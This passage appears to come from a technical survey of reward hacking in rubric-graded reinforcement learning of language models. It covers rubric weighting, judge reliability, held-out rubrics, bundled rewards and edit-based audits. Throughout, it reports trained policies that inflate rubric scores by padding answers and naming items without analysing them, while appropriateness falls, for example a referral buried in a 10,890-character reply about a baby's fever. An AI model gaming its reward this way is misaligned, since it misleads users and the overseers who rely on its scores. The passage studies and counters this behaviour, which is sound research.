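If uneven weights cause the sacrifice, then weighting every dimension equally should reduce it. Xia and colleagues standardised the scores on each dimension within the group of answers to a prompt, then averaged them with equal weights. Suppose a group has only two answers, and content carries 80 per cent of the weight and style 20. A padded answer scores 0.9 on content and 0 on style, and a readable one scores 0.6 and 1. The ordinary totals are 0.72 and 0.68, so training favours the padded answer. After standardising, the padded answer gets +1 and −1 and the readable one gets −1 and +1, so both average 0 and training no longer favours the padded one.

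The table shows benchmark results, averaged over steps 400 to 600 for the trained models. Xia and colleagues also tested *Rubric Dropout* at two rates, and the table gives the better result for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary reward | Random dropout | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
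| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The total rubric score rose about as fast with balancing as without it, so slower training doesn't explain the gains. The decorrelated declines became smaller and the conciseness scores held up better, but a reward that gives more weight to neglected dimensions should produce both effects. The gain on GPQA Diamond is more convincing because its multiple-choice questions are scored against known answers rather than a rubric. Balancing helped least in medicine, where the rubrics weight the dimensions most evenly. This fits the explanation, but three domains are too few to establish it. The results also include only one figure for each method, so they don't show how much repeated runs would vary.

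Answers still grew longer with balancing. On Arena-Hard, the average answer at step 600 was 13 per cent shorter than with the ordinary reward, but it had grown by 37 per cent since step 400, almost the same as the 38 per cent growth under the ordinary reward. Answer length may have been following a similar trend from a lower starting point.

When Xia and colleagues averaged the dimension scores with equal weights, without standardising them first, the late win rate fell to 64.8, below the ordinary reward's 67.4. They attribute this to dimensions with widely spread scores dominating the average. But standardising also magnifies small and possibly mistaken differences between nearly identical answers, as GRPO already does with total scores.

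Balancing can't restore a dimension that the rubric lacks, and the rubric for a single prompt covers only two to five dimensions. For the chat task, Xia and colleagues added the score of a reward model trained on preferences between answers. They put this score last in the order so that decorrelation kept only the part the rubric didn't already predict. The late win rate reached 79.6, compared with 78.1 for simply adding the two rewards and 77.1 for the preference model alone. Most of the improvement came from the preference model, and decorrelation added a little. Arena-Hard also scores overall preference, which probably favoured the preference model.

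### Criteria that reward inclusion and criteria that penalise faults

A rubric can also be divided into presence criteria, which an answer passes by containing something, and absence criteria, which it passes by avoiding a fault. Padding can satisfy only presence criteria, so a policy that pads should gain only on those. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into these two kinds and compared pass rates before and after training with their strong judge.

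| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Base model | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
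| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Weighted by their shares, presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the total score and absence criteria took away less than 0.2, so even a large increase in faults would barely have changed the total. The biggest gains were on disclaimers and mentions of a topic, which a stock sentence can often satisfy. Specific statements gained about half as much as mentions. Advice to see a doctor is often useful, though, so the gain on disclaimers may be a real improvement.

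The small fall on absence criteria may be chance. If weights are similar across criteria, there are about 1,100 absence criteria and the margin of error on the change is roughly 4 points, so it is safer to call their pass rate flat. The 6.3-point fall on forbidden content is harder to dismiss. The pass rate for forbidden content also fell on HealthBench, from 73.9 to 69.4 per cent. Absence criteria carry 22.5 per cent of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, and their overall pass rate stayed level (71.2 and 70.9 per cent), while the pass rate for presence criteria rose from 40.6 to 49.3 per cent.

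A rise on one kind of criterion with no change on the other could also reflect real improvement. A policy that learned more medicine and made no new mistakes would produce the same two results. The split shows where the rubric offers little protection, but the evidence that quality fell in this run is that the rubric-free judges preferred the base model.

### Length can produce both patterns

Longer answers have more chances to contain whatever a criterion requires. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, among answers to the same prompt, length had a correlation of 0.53 with the pass rate on presence criteria and −0.01 with the pass rate on absence criteria.

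Length can therefore make criteria correlate even when the judge has no halo effect. If two criteria each correlate with length at 0.5 and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. As answers get longer, verdicts on content improve together and verdicts on conciseness worsen, so length alone produces both warning patterns. Reporting them as two independent signs of hacking would count the same evidence twice.

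Comparing answers of similar length helps here too. If the correlation between two criteria disappears, length probably caused it, though that doesn't show that the extra length did any harm.

### Why correlations fall without any hacking

A correlation between yes-or-no verdicts has a ceiling, which drops when the pass rates move apart. If the pass rates are $p$ and $q$, with $p$ the larger, the overlap can't exceed $q$, and the highest possible correlation is

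$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}}$$

Suppose 95 of 100 answers pass one criterion and 60 pass another. The correlation between the two criteria can then be at most 0.28, which it reaches when all 60 also pass the first. If both criteria started at 60 per cent with a correlation of 0.5, training that raised one to 95 per cent and left the other at 60 would have to lower the correlation to 0.28 or less. The criteria would seem less related because the policy's answers nearly always pass one of them.

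A check on correlations should therefore report pass rates alongside them. Dividing each correlation by the maximum its pass rates allow also helps, though the ratio becomes unstable when very few answers fail. Saturation can also distort the decorrelated score, because a dimension already near full marks can't rise as much as one with more room, so its decorrelated score falls. This could explain a stagnating dimension, but not a steady decline in raw scores like the one for conciseness.

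The choice of dimensions can also make a chance result look significant. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping was manual and that other people might choose a different one. If noise alone gives each of five independent dimensions a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to fall significantly, at least one will appear to fall in 12 per cent of runs. Trying several groupings and reporting the most striking result makes a false alarm even more likely, so the experimenter should fix the dimensions before looking at the scores.

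### What reliability coefficients measure

Psychologists often summarise the relations among test items in a single number. For yes-or-no items, that number is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, a special case of Cronbach's alpha. With $K$ criteria, pass rates $p_j$ and a variance $s^2$ in the number of criteria that answers pass, it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

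The coefficient is high when answers that pass one criterion tend to pass the others. It can be computed from a judge's verdicts without human labels, but the result isn't necessarily a measure of the judge's reliability.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why KR-20, which measures how consistent yes/no items are with one another, should not be read as a measure of a judge's reliability. Zhu built 210 short science answers from known parts, so that the right verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.7 per cent of verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the answer key. A perfect grader would therefore have had almost the same mediocre "reliability", because KR-20 mostly reflected the answers being graded.

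In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality. This is a serious problem for tracking a training run, because answers to a prompt often become more alike during training, and the coefficient could then fall sharply even if the judge graded as well as before.

Errors can also raise the coefficient. If the judge's mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. It was higher because the mistakes clustered within the same answers and questions, which made the criteria seem to agree. Halo has the same effect, so a judge that gives every criterion the same verdict can look more reliable than one that considers each separately. Feuer and colleagues compared four judges on the same benchmark, using Cronbach's alpha as part of their measure of validity. Zhu points out that a shared benchmark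 removes the influence of the answers, but the judge with the highest alpha still isn't necessarily the most accurate.

Zhu tested one judge on artificial answers, many of which repeat the checklist's wording, so the judge's error rate is weak evidence of how it grades ordinary answers. The argument about what the coefficient measures doesn't depend on that rate. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails each checklist item, which requires correct labels for at least a sample of answers. In this test, the judge passed 10.4 per cent of the items that were absent from the answers and failed 0.1 per cent of those that were present. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, which a single coefficient for the whole rubric can't show.

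## Does the improvement survive a different rubric?

Grading answers on the training criteria can't reveal what those criteria leave out, so an experimenter can regrade the same answers under criteria that weren't used in training. If the checkpoint beats the base model on the training rubric but not on the new one, the gain depended on the rubric. The judge has to stay the same, because otherwise a different result could come from either the training rubric's omissions or the judges' errors.

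### Four ways to change the rubric

The table applies four kinds of change to the bicarbonate rubric.

| Change | Example | What a lost gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the criteria | "Gives a four-hour dose of roughly 150 mEq" | The gain depended on particular phrasing |
| Use criteria that the same author held back | "Says when to repeat the blood tests" | The policy learned the listed items but not the wider subject |
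| Use a rubric by an independent author | "Puts the dose before the background" | The original author left something out or had other priorities |
| Combine the same verdicts differently | Formula and dose earn points only if both are met | Easy criteria made up for a missed important one |

Held-back criteria share their author's blind spots. If the author never thought about padding, the held-back criteria won't cover it either. Someone who writes a rubric independently may notice the omission, but may also have a different idea of what makes a good answer.

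The easiest check is to combine the verdicts differently, because the judge has already given them. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) recalculated scores on a 16-criterion Korean writing rubric in several ways, including with equal weights. All four language models still outscored the students, but the size of the gap and the order of the models changed. The direction of a gain is therefore likely to be more robust than its size.

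### Does the judge respond to the criterion?

A new rubric is useless if the judge's verdicts hardly depend on what the criteria require. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 HealthBench conversations and answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the criteria, so each verdict should have reversed too. Verdicts reversed in only 16.8 per cent of pairs with Gemma and 32.2 per cent with LLaMA, two families of open-weight models. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since another small model wrote them. Still, a judge that behaves like this would confirm a gain under almost any new rubric. Adding a few reversed criteria to the new rubric is an easy test for this problem.

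A judge can also change its verdict when only the wording changes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (*JudgeSense*, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions with the same meaning. They then repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often verdicts change without rewording. Rewording caused more disagreement than repetition on all four tasks, but the difference was large enough to matter in practice on only two. The effect was largest for ratings from 1 to 5. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that reordering or paraphrasing a rubric tends to shift scores more when the scoring method relies directly on the rubric's text.

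A check with reworded criteria therefore needs the base model's answers for comparison. If rewording lowers the checkpoint's score by 8 points and the base model's by 7, the judge is probably just unstable. If the checkpoint loses 8 points but the base model loses only 1, the checkpoint has probably learned to exploit the original phrasing.

### A gain on one new rubric and a loss on another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most detailed evidence on independently written criteria. In that paper, medical training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage, the usual HealthBench score, but more than halved its appropriateness score. The training rubrics were generated automatically, and the reward did not use DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that graded answers for both scores.

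The paper treats coverage as the score that training optimises, but the training criteria came from a different dataset, and physicians wrote both the coverage and the appropriateness criteria in HealthBench. The improvement therefore held up on one independent rubric, coverage, but not on the other, appropriateness. The coverage criteria, like the training criteria, mostly require particular content. The appropriateness criteria require the answer to get the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. A rubric by a new author can therefore still miss an omission if its criteria require the same kind of thing as the training criteria.

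One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria for the case. One required a clear referral not obscured by verbosity, and the other required the answer to ask for missing details or give advice for each likely situation.

In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, almost two-thirds of the total loss, and ended at 23.8 after 300. An experimenter who checked for over-training only late in the run would have missed most of the decline. Appropriateness also fell in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5.

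These scores depend on how a model applies the physicians' criteria. On a separate set of HealthBench answers that physicians had graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on a balanced version of F1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. That is reasonable agreement, but the test did not use answers from the trained policies.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

The paper traces much of the loss to the weighted sum. If a policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and all the weights are positive, its expected reward is

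$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising a criterion's pass rate by one point adds reward in proportion to its weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. A correct decision about emergency care may need clinical reasoning that the policy can't do reliably, while a reminder to drink water is easy to add. If the two have equal weights, the policy can get the decision wrong and make up the lost points by adding the reminder.

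The alternative is to put related criteria into bundles and give credit for a bundle only when the answer satisfies all of it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer meets a wanted criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. With $W_b$ for the total weight in bundle $b$, ignoring signs, the score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_b W_b \prod_{i \in b} q_i}{\sum_b W_b}$$

Under the weighted sum, the terse and dose-free answers to the bicarbonate prompt both scored 10/15. Grouping the criteria into all-or-nothing bundles breaks this tie. If the formula and the dose form one bundle worth 10 points, and the explanation and the risk warning form another worth 5, the terse answer earns the first bundle and still scores 10/15. The dose-free answer loses all 10 points for the missing dose and scores 5/15.

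Bundling also changes how much the policy gains from improving on each criterion. Suppose a bundle contains an easy criterion that the policy meets 90 per cent of the time and a hard one that it meets 20 per cent of the time, and that the two are independent. Raising the hard criterion's pass rate by one percentage point raises the chance of meeting both by 0.9 points, while the same increase for the easy criterion raises it by only 0.2 points.

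But bundles can be too large. When every criterion went into one bundle, all the answers in about two-thirds of the groups received the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. The paper's method, ProRubric, uses two to five bundles. It also rewrites each bundle as a short description and adds a failure clause, which withholds the bundle's credit if an answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. This makes compensation harder but doesn't prevent it, because points from one bundle can still make up for points lost in another.

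### What happened when the researchers changed the reward

The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in bundles | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
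| One rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

Bundling the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Across three random seeds, the gain over the weighted-sum run with the same seed was 14.5, 3.5 and 8.8 points, so bundling helped each time, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the points for formatting and duplicates did not help.

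This doesn't completely isolate the arithmetic. The judge gave one verdict on each bundle, so the researchers changed the question as well as how the verdicts combine. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often overlook part of a compound criterion, which should have worked against bundling. But a judge that considers several criteria together may also respond to the answer as a whole, especially when it gives a single rating for the entire list.

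The last row counts against the paper's claim that the medical criteria are not to blame. The extra criterion assesses whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as bundling did, and adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. So the lack of such a criterion in the original rubric also mattered. The new criterion carried as much weight as an average ProRubric bundle, between a sixth and a third of the total, and might have helped less with a smaller weight.

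### Length, judge, data and the training penalty

Length is the most obvious possible explanation, since the trained policy wrote almost four times as much as the untrained model. Halving the response limit made its answers 42 per cent shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, so cutting the answers is not enough to fix the problem. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and every policy in the experiment that averaged under 5,000 characters scored above 41 on appropriateness. Most of those policies had also learned less from the reward, so the results don't fully separate the effect of length from that of the amount of training.

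Appropriateness scores also fell under a different evaluation judge. GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, gave a score of 33.7 before training and 14.4 after. It and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked eleven models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

To test whether the data caused the fall in appropriateness, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model to imitate answers released with the training dataset. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so exposure to this kind of data doesn't by itself cause the fall. But imitation doesn't let a policy search for shortcuts, so we can't tell from this test whether the fall came from the weighted sum or from other effects of reinforcement learning.

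The fine-tuned model's ordinary HealthBench score was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's, but its appropriateness was far higher. A model of this size can therefore gain coverage without giving up appropriateness. However, its score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

The remaining control was a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves further from its starting point. Weak penalties lowered coverage but left appropriateness at 26 to 28. The strongest penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but mostly by keeping the policy from learning, since coverage finished only 1.8 points above the untrained model's.

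### Domains where the trained policy won

The same weighted sum had very different effects outside medicine. The researchers trained a policy in each of four domains and had two judges who couldn't see the rubric compare its answers with the untrained model's. They also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score answers to 200 prompts per domain on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, adapting to the user, including only useful material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

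| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained model | Change on general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

The preference figures exclude ties and pairs on which a judge's choice changed with the order of the responses. In writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time, and the results on the general criteria also favored it. In dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly preferred the trained model, but GPT-5.6-luna's preference was weak. Over three runs, GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model 99 times and the untrained one 81 times, with 114 ties, which is compatible with no preference.

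In science, the judges reached opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, yet it passed almost none of those winning answers on the general criterion about useful material. It apparently gave more weight to their completeness than to their extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did the opposite. Whether the trained policy's answers are better therefore depends on whether the reader wants a survey or a focused explanation.

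Writing fits the compensation argument least well. Like the medical rubrics, the writing rubrics have roughly 30 wanted criteria per prompt, and training used the same weighted sum, but quality improved on every measure in the table. A weighted sum therefore allows compensation, but that compensation isn't always harmful. Easy points may do less damage in writing if the features that earn them also please readers. The paper's edits to answers before training give some evidence of what each domain's rubric rewards, but the paper doesn't explain why writing improved.

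Bundling also helped less in science. Bundling the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points on the general criteria, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten descriptions. The science rubrics were shorter and included penalties, and four domains are too few to tell whether the subject or the form of the rubric made the difference.

### An independent rubric during training

HealthBench also served as an independent rubric in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. As described earlier, the weak-judge run peaked at step 200 and then declined. The paper says that it had lost 25 per cent of its gain by step 450, but the listed scores give a smaller figure:

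$$\frac{29.25 - 27.73}{29.25 - 21.43} = 0.19$$

The peak is the highest of ten measurements, so even this loss may be partly due to chance. But the panel's score on the training rubrics peaked at step 250 in the same run, so progress stopped at roughly the same point under two different sets of criteria.

The check changed the prompts and the judge along with the rubric, so we can't attribute the decline to the rubric alone. We also can't rule out that both sets of rubrics leave out the same things. The strong-judge run kept almost all of its HealthBench gain, although raters without a rubric narrowly preferred the base model on HealthBench prompts. Like the training rubrics, HealthBench's rubrics mostly give points for what an answer includes, so the benchmark shares much of their weakness.

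HealthBench's criteria matched the raters' preferences more closely than the training rubrics did. Excluding ties, judges with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5 per cent of HealthBench prompts, compared with 27.8 per cent of the original prompts. But they still disagreed on about two in five HealthBench prompts, so HealthBench scores can't establish whether the responses improved overall.

### Dividing a gap between judge and rubric

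A new rubric doesn't correct a judge's errors. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, while the scores Claude gave fell. Anyone who had changed only the rubric would have concluded that the improvement was real. The remedy is to change the judge and the rubric one at a time.

In an invented example, an experimenter grades the same 300 pairs of answers three times. For each grading, the experimenter calculates the percentage of prompts on which the checkpoint outscores the base model, counting each tie as half a win, and subtracts 50.

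| Judge | Rubric | Checkpoint's win rate | Difference from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | Training rubric | 70% | +20 |
| Reference judge | Training rubric | 62% | +12 |
| Reference judge | New rubric | 47% | −3 |

The apparent advantage of 20 points has become a deficit of 3, a fall of 23 points, which splits into two steps:

$$20 - (-3) = (20 - 12) + \bigl(12 - (-3)\bigr) = 8 + 15$$

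Changing the judge removes 8 points, which we can attribute to judge error, and changing the rubric removes the other 15, which we can attribute to what the training rubric omits or how it combines its criteria. Both attributions assume that the reference judge and the new rubric are the better measures. The margin of error depends on how often the winner changes. If switching to the reference judge changes the result against the checkpoint on 14 per cent of prompts and in its favour on 6 per cent, the margin on the 8 points is about 5 points.

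The split can also depend on the order of the changes. Suppose the training judge gives the checkpoint an advantage of 9 points under the new rubric. Changing the rubric first removes 11 points, and then changing the judge removes 12. The total is still 23, but judge error now appears to account for more than half of it. Reporting all four combinations of judge and rubric avoids having to choose an order.

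*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has a real example of such a grid. It also reports the policies' grades from Doubao-lite, a model in the training judge's family.

| Evaluation judge | Change in coverage | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | +17.7 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |

Coverage rose and appropriateness fell under both judges, so the choice of criteria explains the change of sign with either one. But Doubao-lite scored the trained policy more favourably than the other judge did, by 12.2 points on coverage and 19.9 on appropriateness, so a single correction for judge error would not fit both criteria.

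The invented example uses win rates because raw scores from different rubrics have no common scale. Before training, the model scored 26.6 on coverage and 54.1 on appropriateness. This 27.5-point gap arose without any hacking, because the coverage criteria are harder to meet.

Comparing changes from the starting scores doesn't solve this, because a point can represent a different amount of improvement on each rubric, even when the verdicts are identical. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated their strong-judge policy's HealthBench scores in two ways. The policy gained 9.6 points under the benchmark's usual formula and 6.5 under one that gives points for avoiding faults. The two formulas rank the answers to any one prompt the same way, so they give the same win rate.

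Win rates can still mislead when rubrics have different numbers of criteria. HealthBench's appropriateness set has only about two criteria per prompt, so many pairs will tie, whereas a rubric with 30 criteria seldom produces ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the ties pull the win rate on the shorter rubric closer to 50%, which can look like an effect of the rubric's content. It helps to report the ties separately.

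### When the new rubric has the same omission

The easiest way to get a new rubric is to have a language model write one, but that model may leave out the same things as the one that wrote the training rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. On a random sample of 100 pairs, two human annotators picked the preferred answer 92 per cent of the time with the expert rubrics and 61 per cent with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini itself picked it 83 per cent of the time with the expert rubrics and 54 per cent with its own.

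The same annotators worked in both conditions, so the rubrics account for the difference. In one case, a user asks what 120,000 will save over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3 per cent. A policy trained on generated rubrics could learn to invent missing facts, and a second generated rubric might also reward this.

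Generating more criteria doesn't necessarily supply the missing ones. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of generating rubrics, which recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria. With GPT-4o-mini, raising the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32 changed accuracy from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent. Agreement among many generated rubrics is therefore weak evidence that they cover everything important.

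The gap may be a different size for ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. But rubric-trained policies often write answers like that, so these pairs are still relevant here.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) ranked eight recent models' answers to each HealthBench prompt under generated rubrics and under the physicians' rubric. Even with the best of six methods for generating rubrics, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.39. Noise probably lowers this figure, since each ranking covers only eight answers and some may be close in quality.

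Training on generated rubrics can still improve a model's scores on criteria written by physicians. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on their generated rubrics, and its score on 500 held-out HealthBench prompts rose by 20.5 per cent. The rubric generator had been given human-written example answers to the training prompts, which made its rubrics less independent of the benchmark. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), three models trained on general chat prompts, rather than specifically medical ones, also improved on HealthBench-Hard.

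These results are evidence that at least some gains from generated rubrics are real. But both studies used HealthBench's ordinary score, which also rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while appropriateness fell by half. Criteria about whether the answer suits the user would be a harder test.

### Different priorities, and rubrics used too often

Two rubrics can disagree because the people who wrote them want different things. On ResearchQA, whose criteria reward broad coverage of the scientific literature, the 4-billion-parameter ProRubric policy scored 61.1 and the ordinary weighted-sum policy scored 62.9. ProRubric tended to summarise the main methods and leave out some niche ones that the other policy listed. This makes its answers less useful to someone compiling a complete review, but possibly more useful to someone who wants a short explanation.

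An experimenter should therefore decide what the new rubric is meant to measure before looking at the results. It also helps to test the rubric on pairs of answers that experts have compared without using it. If the new rubric predicts the experts' preferences no better than the training rubric does, a disagreement between the two rubrics is weak evidence of hacking. The test should include answers from late checkpoints, because a rubric that works well on the base model's answers may miss faults that appear only during training.

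A rubric also stops being held out once someone uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each one's score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and reporting it would present luck as improvement. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of prompts corrects for this.

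Fresh prompts don't help if researchers have adapted the reward to the held-out criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't count its appropriateness criterion as part of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. A policy trained with that criterion needs a test on other criteria, preferably ones that nobody consulted while designing the reward.

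## What do controlled edits reveal before training begins?

All the comparisons above need answers from a trained policy. Controlled edits take less compute because they need only the base model's answers, the rubric and the training judge. The experimenter changes an answer in a known way, has the judge grade both versions, and checks whether the score moved as it should. If a worthless change raises the score, training will probably reinforce that change.

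The test needs two kinds of edit. Some edits preserve quality, such as rewording a sentence, and should leave the score unchanged. Others damage quality, such as deleting the main advice, and should lower it. Stability under harmless edits is worthless evidence by itself, because a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 is perfectly stable. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{harmless edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{damaging edit})$$

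The judge that always gives 7 has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Both average 0.5, so we can't distinguish them by the average alone.

As defined here, $R$ counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction. An audit of a reward should also record the direction, because training on a score that rises after a damaging edit would reinforce the damage.

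### One answer, four edits

The terse answer to the bicarbonate prompt calculates 780 mEq, recommends 150 mEq over four hours and ends there. It scores 10 out of 15 points. The table shows an invented audit of this answer.

| Edit | Effect on quality | Correct change in points | Observed change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it, keeping the meaning | None | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Add "Partial correction is a key concept here" | None | 0 | +4 | Judge error |
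| Replace "150 mEq" with "a suitable dose" | Worse | −5 | 0 | Judge error |
| Add an unnecessary brain scan | Worse | 0 | 0 | Rubric omission |

The second edit mentions partial correction without explaining it, and the judge wrongly gives credit for the explanation. After the third edit, the judge still gives credit for a dose that is no longer there. In the last row, the judge correctly leaves the score unchanged because no criterion mentions needless tests, so the fault is in the rubric. The audit can distinguish judge errors from rubric faults because it separates the correct score change under the rubric from the edit's effect on quality.

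If the judge responds to the second and third edits together as it does to each separately, an answer with no dose and no explanation scores 14, whereas a correct grader would give it 5.

The starting answer should score below the full 15 points, so that undeserved gains can show up, and above zero, so that the audit can detect damage the judge fails to penalize. A real audit repeats the edits on many prompts to estimate how often the judge makes these errors, and grades some unedited answers twice to measure the noise in its scores.

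### Three hundred clinical cases

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an audit of this kind on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100, under three of the rewards from the previous section.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in bundles | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
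| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The paraphrase shows how much the reward moves when only the wording changes. Compared with that shift, the +7.3 for naming an item is large (95 per cent interval 5.9 to 8.7), while the changes for the needless test and the deleted advice are close to zero. If rewriting an answer adds about a point whatever the edit, deleting the key advice itself lowers the reward by about 2 points, which is still only a third of the gain from naming an item.

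These numbers predict what GRPO will reinforce. Suppose the scores in a group of answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. Naming one item would then give an otherwise average answer an advantage of about +0.7, and deleting the key advice would give it about −0.1. Training should therefore strongly favour naming items and do almost nothing to keep the key advice in the answers. If the effects add, an answer that names an item but omits the key advice still gains about 6 points.

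A change near zero supports a weaker prediction. The +0.3 for a needless test means only that this reward will do little to prevent needless tests, not that training will produce more of them.

ProRubric's failure clauses heavily penalised the needless test, but even this reward fell by only 2.2 points when the key advice was removed. The researchers used similar edits to check the appropriateness criterion that they later added to the rubrics. The judge failed 54.0 per cent of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. The failure rate rose to 81.7 per cent when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, and to 80.5 per cent when they inserted a mildly inappropriate recommendation. It was 57.1 per cent when they deleted the key sentence, almost the same as when they paraphrased the answers (56.3 per cent). The criterion therefore discourages padding but does little to discourage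 leaving out the main point.

### Which predictions did training bear out?

The trained policy's answers grew to almost four times their original length, which is consistent with the prediction about naming. But in the same audit, adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item. Either incentive could explain the growth, and the paper doesn't measure how much of the new text only names items.

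The answers seem to have kept the key advice but made it harder to find, as in the emergency answer that put the call to 911 so late. This makes sense under the weighted sum, where adding material raises a policy's score and nothing in particular rewards removing the advice. The paper doesn't count needless tests in the trained answers, so the prediction about them remains untested.

The audit was less successful at predicting which domains would get worse. The researchers repeated two of the edits on 300 training prompts in each domain. The last column restates the later change on the four general criteria.

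| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

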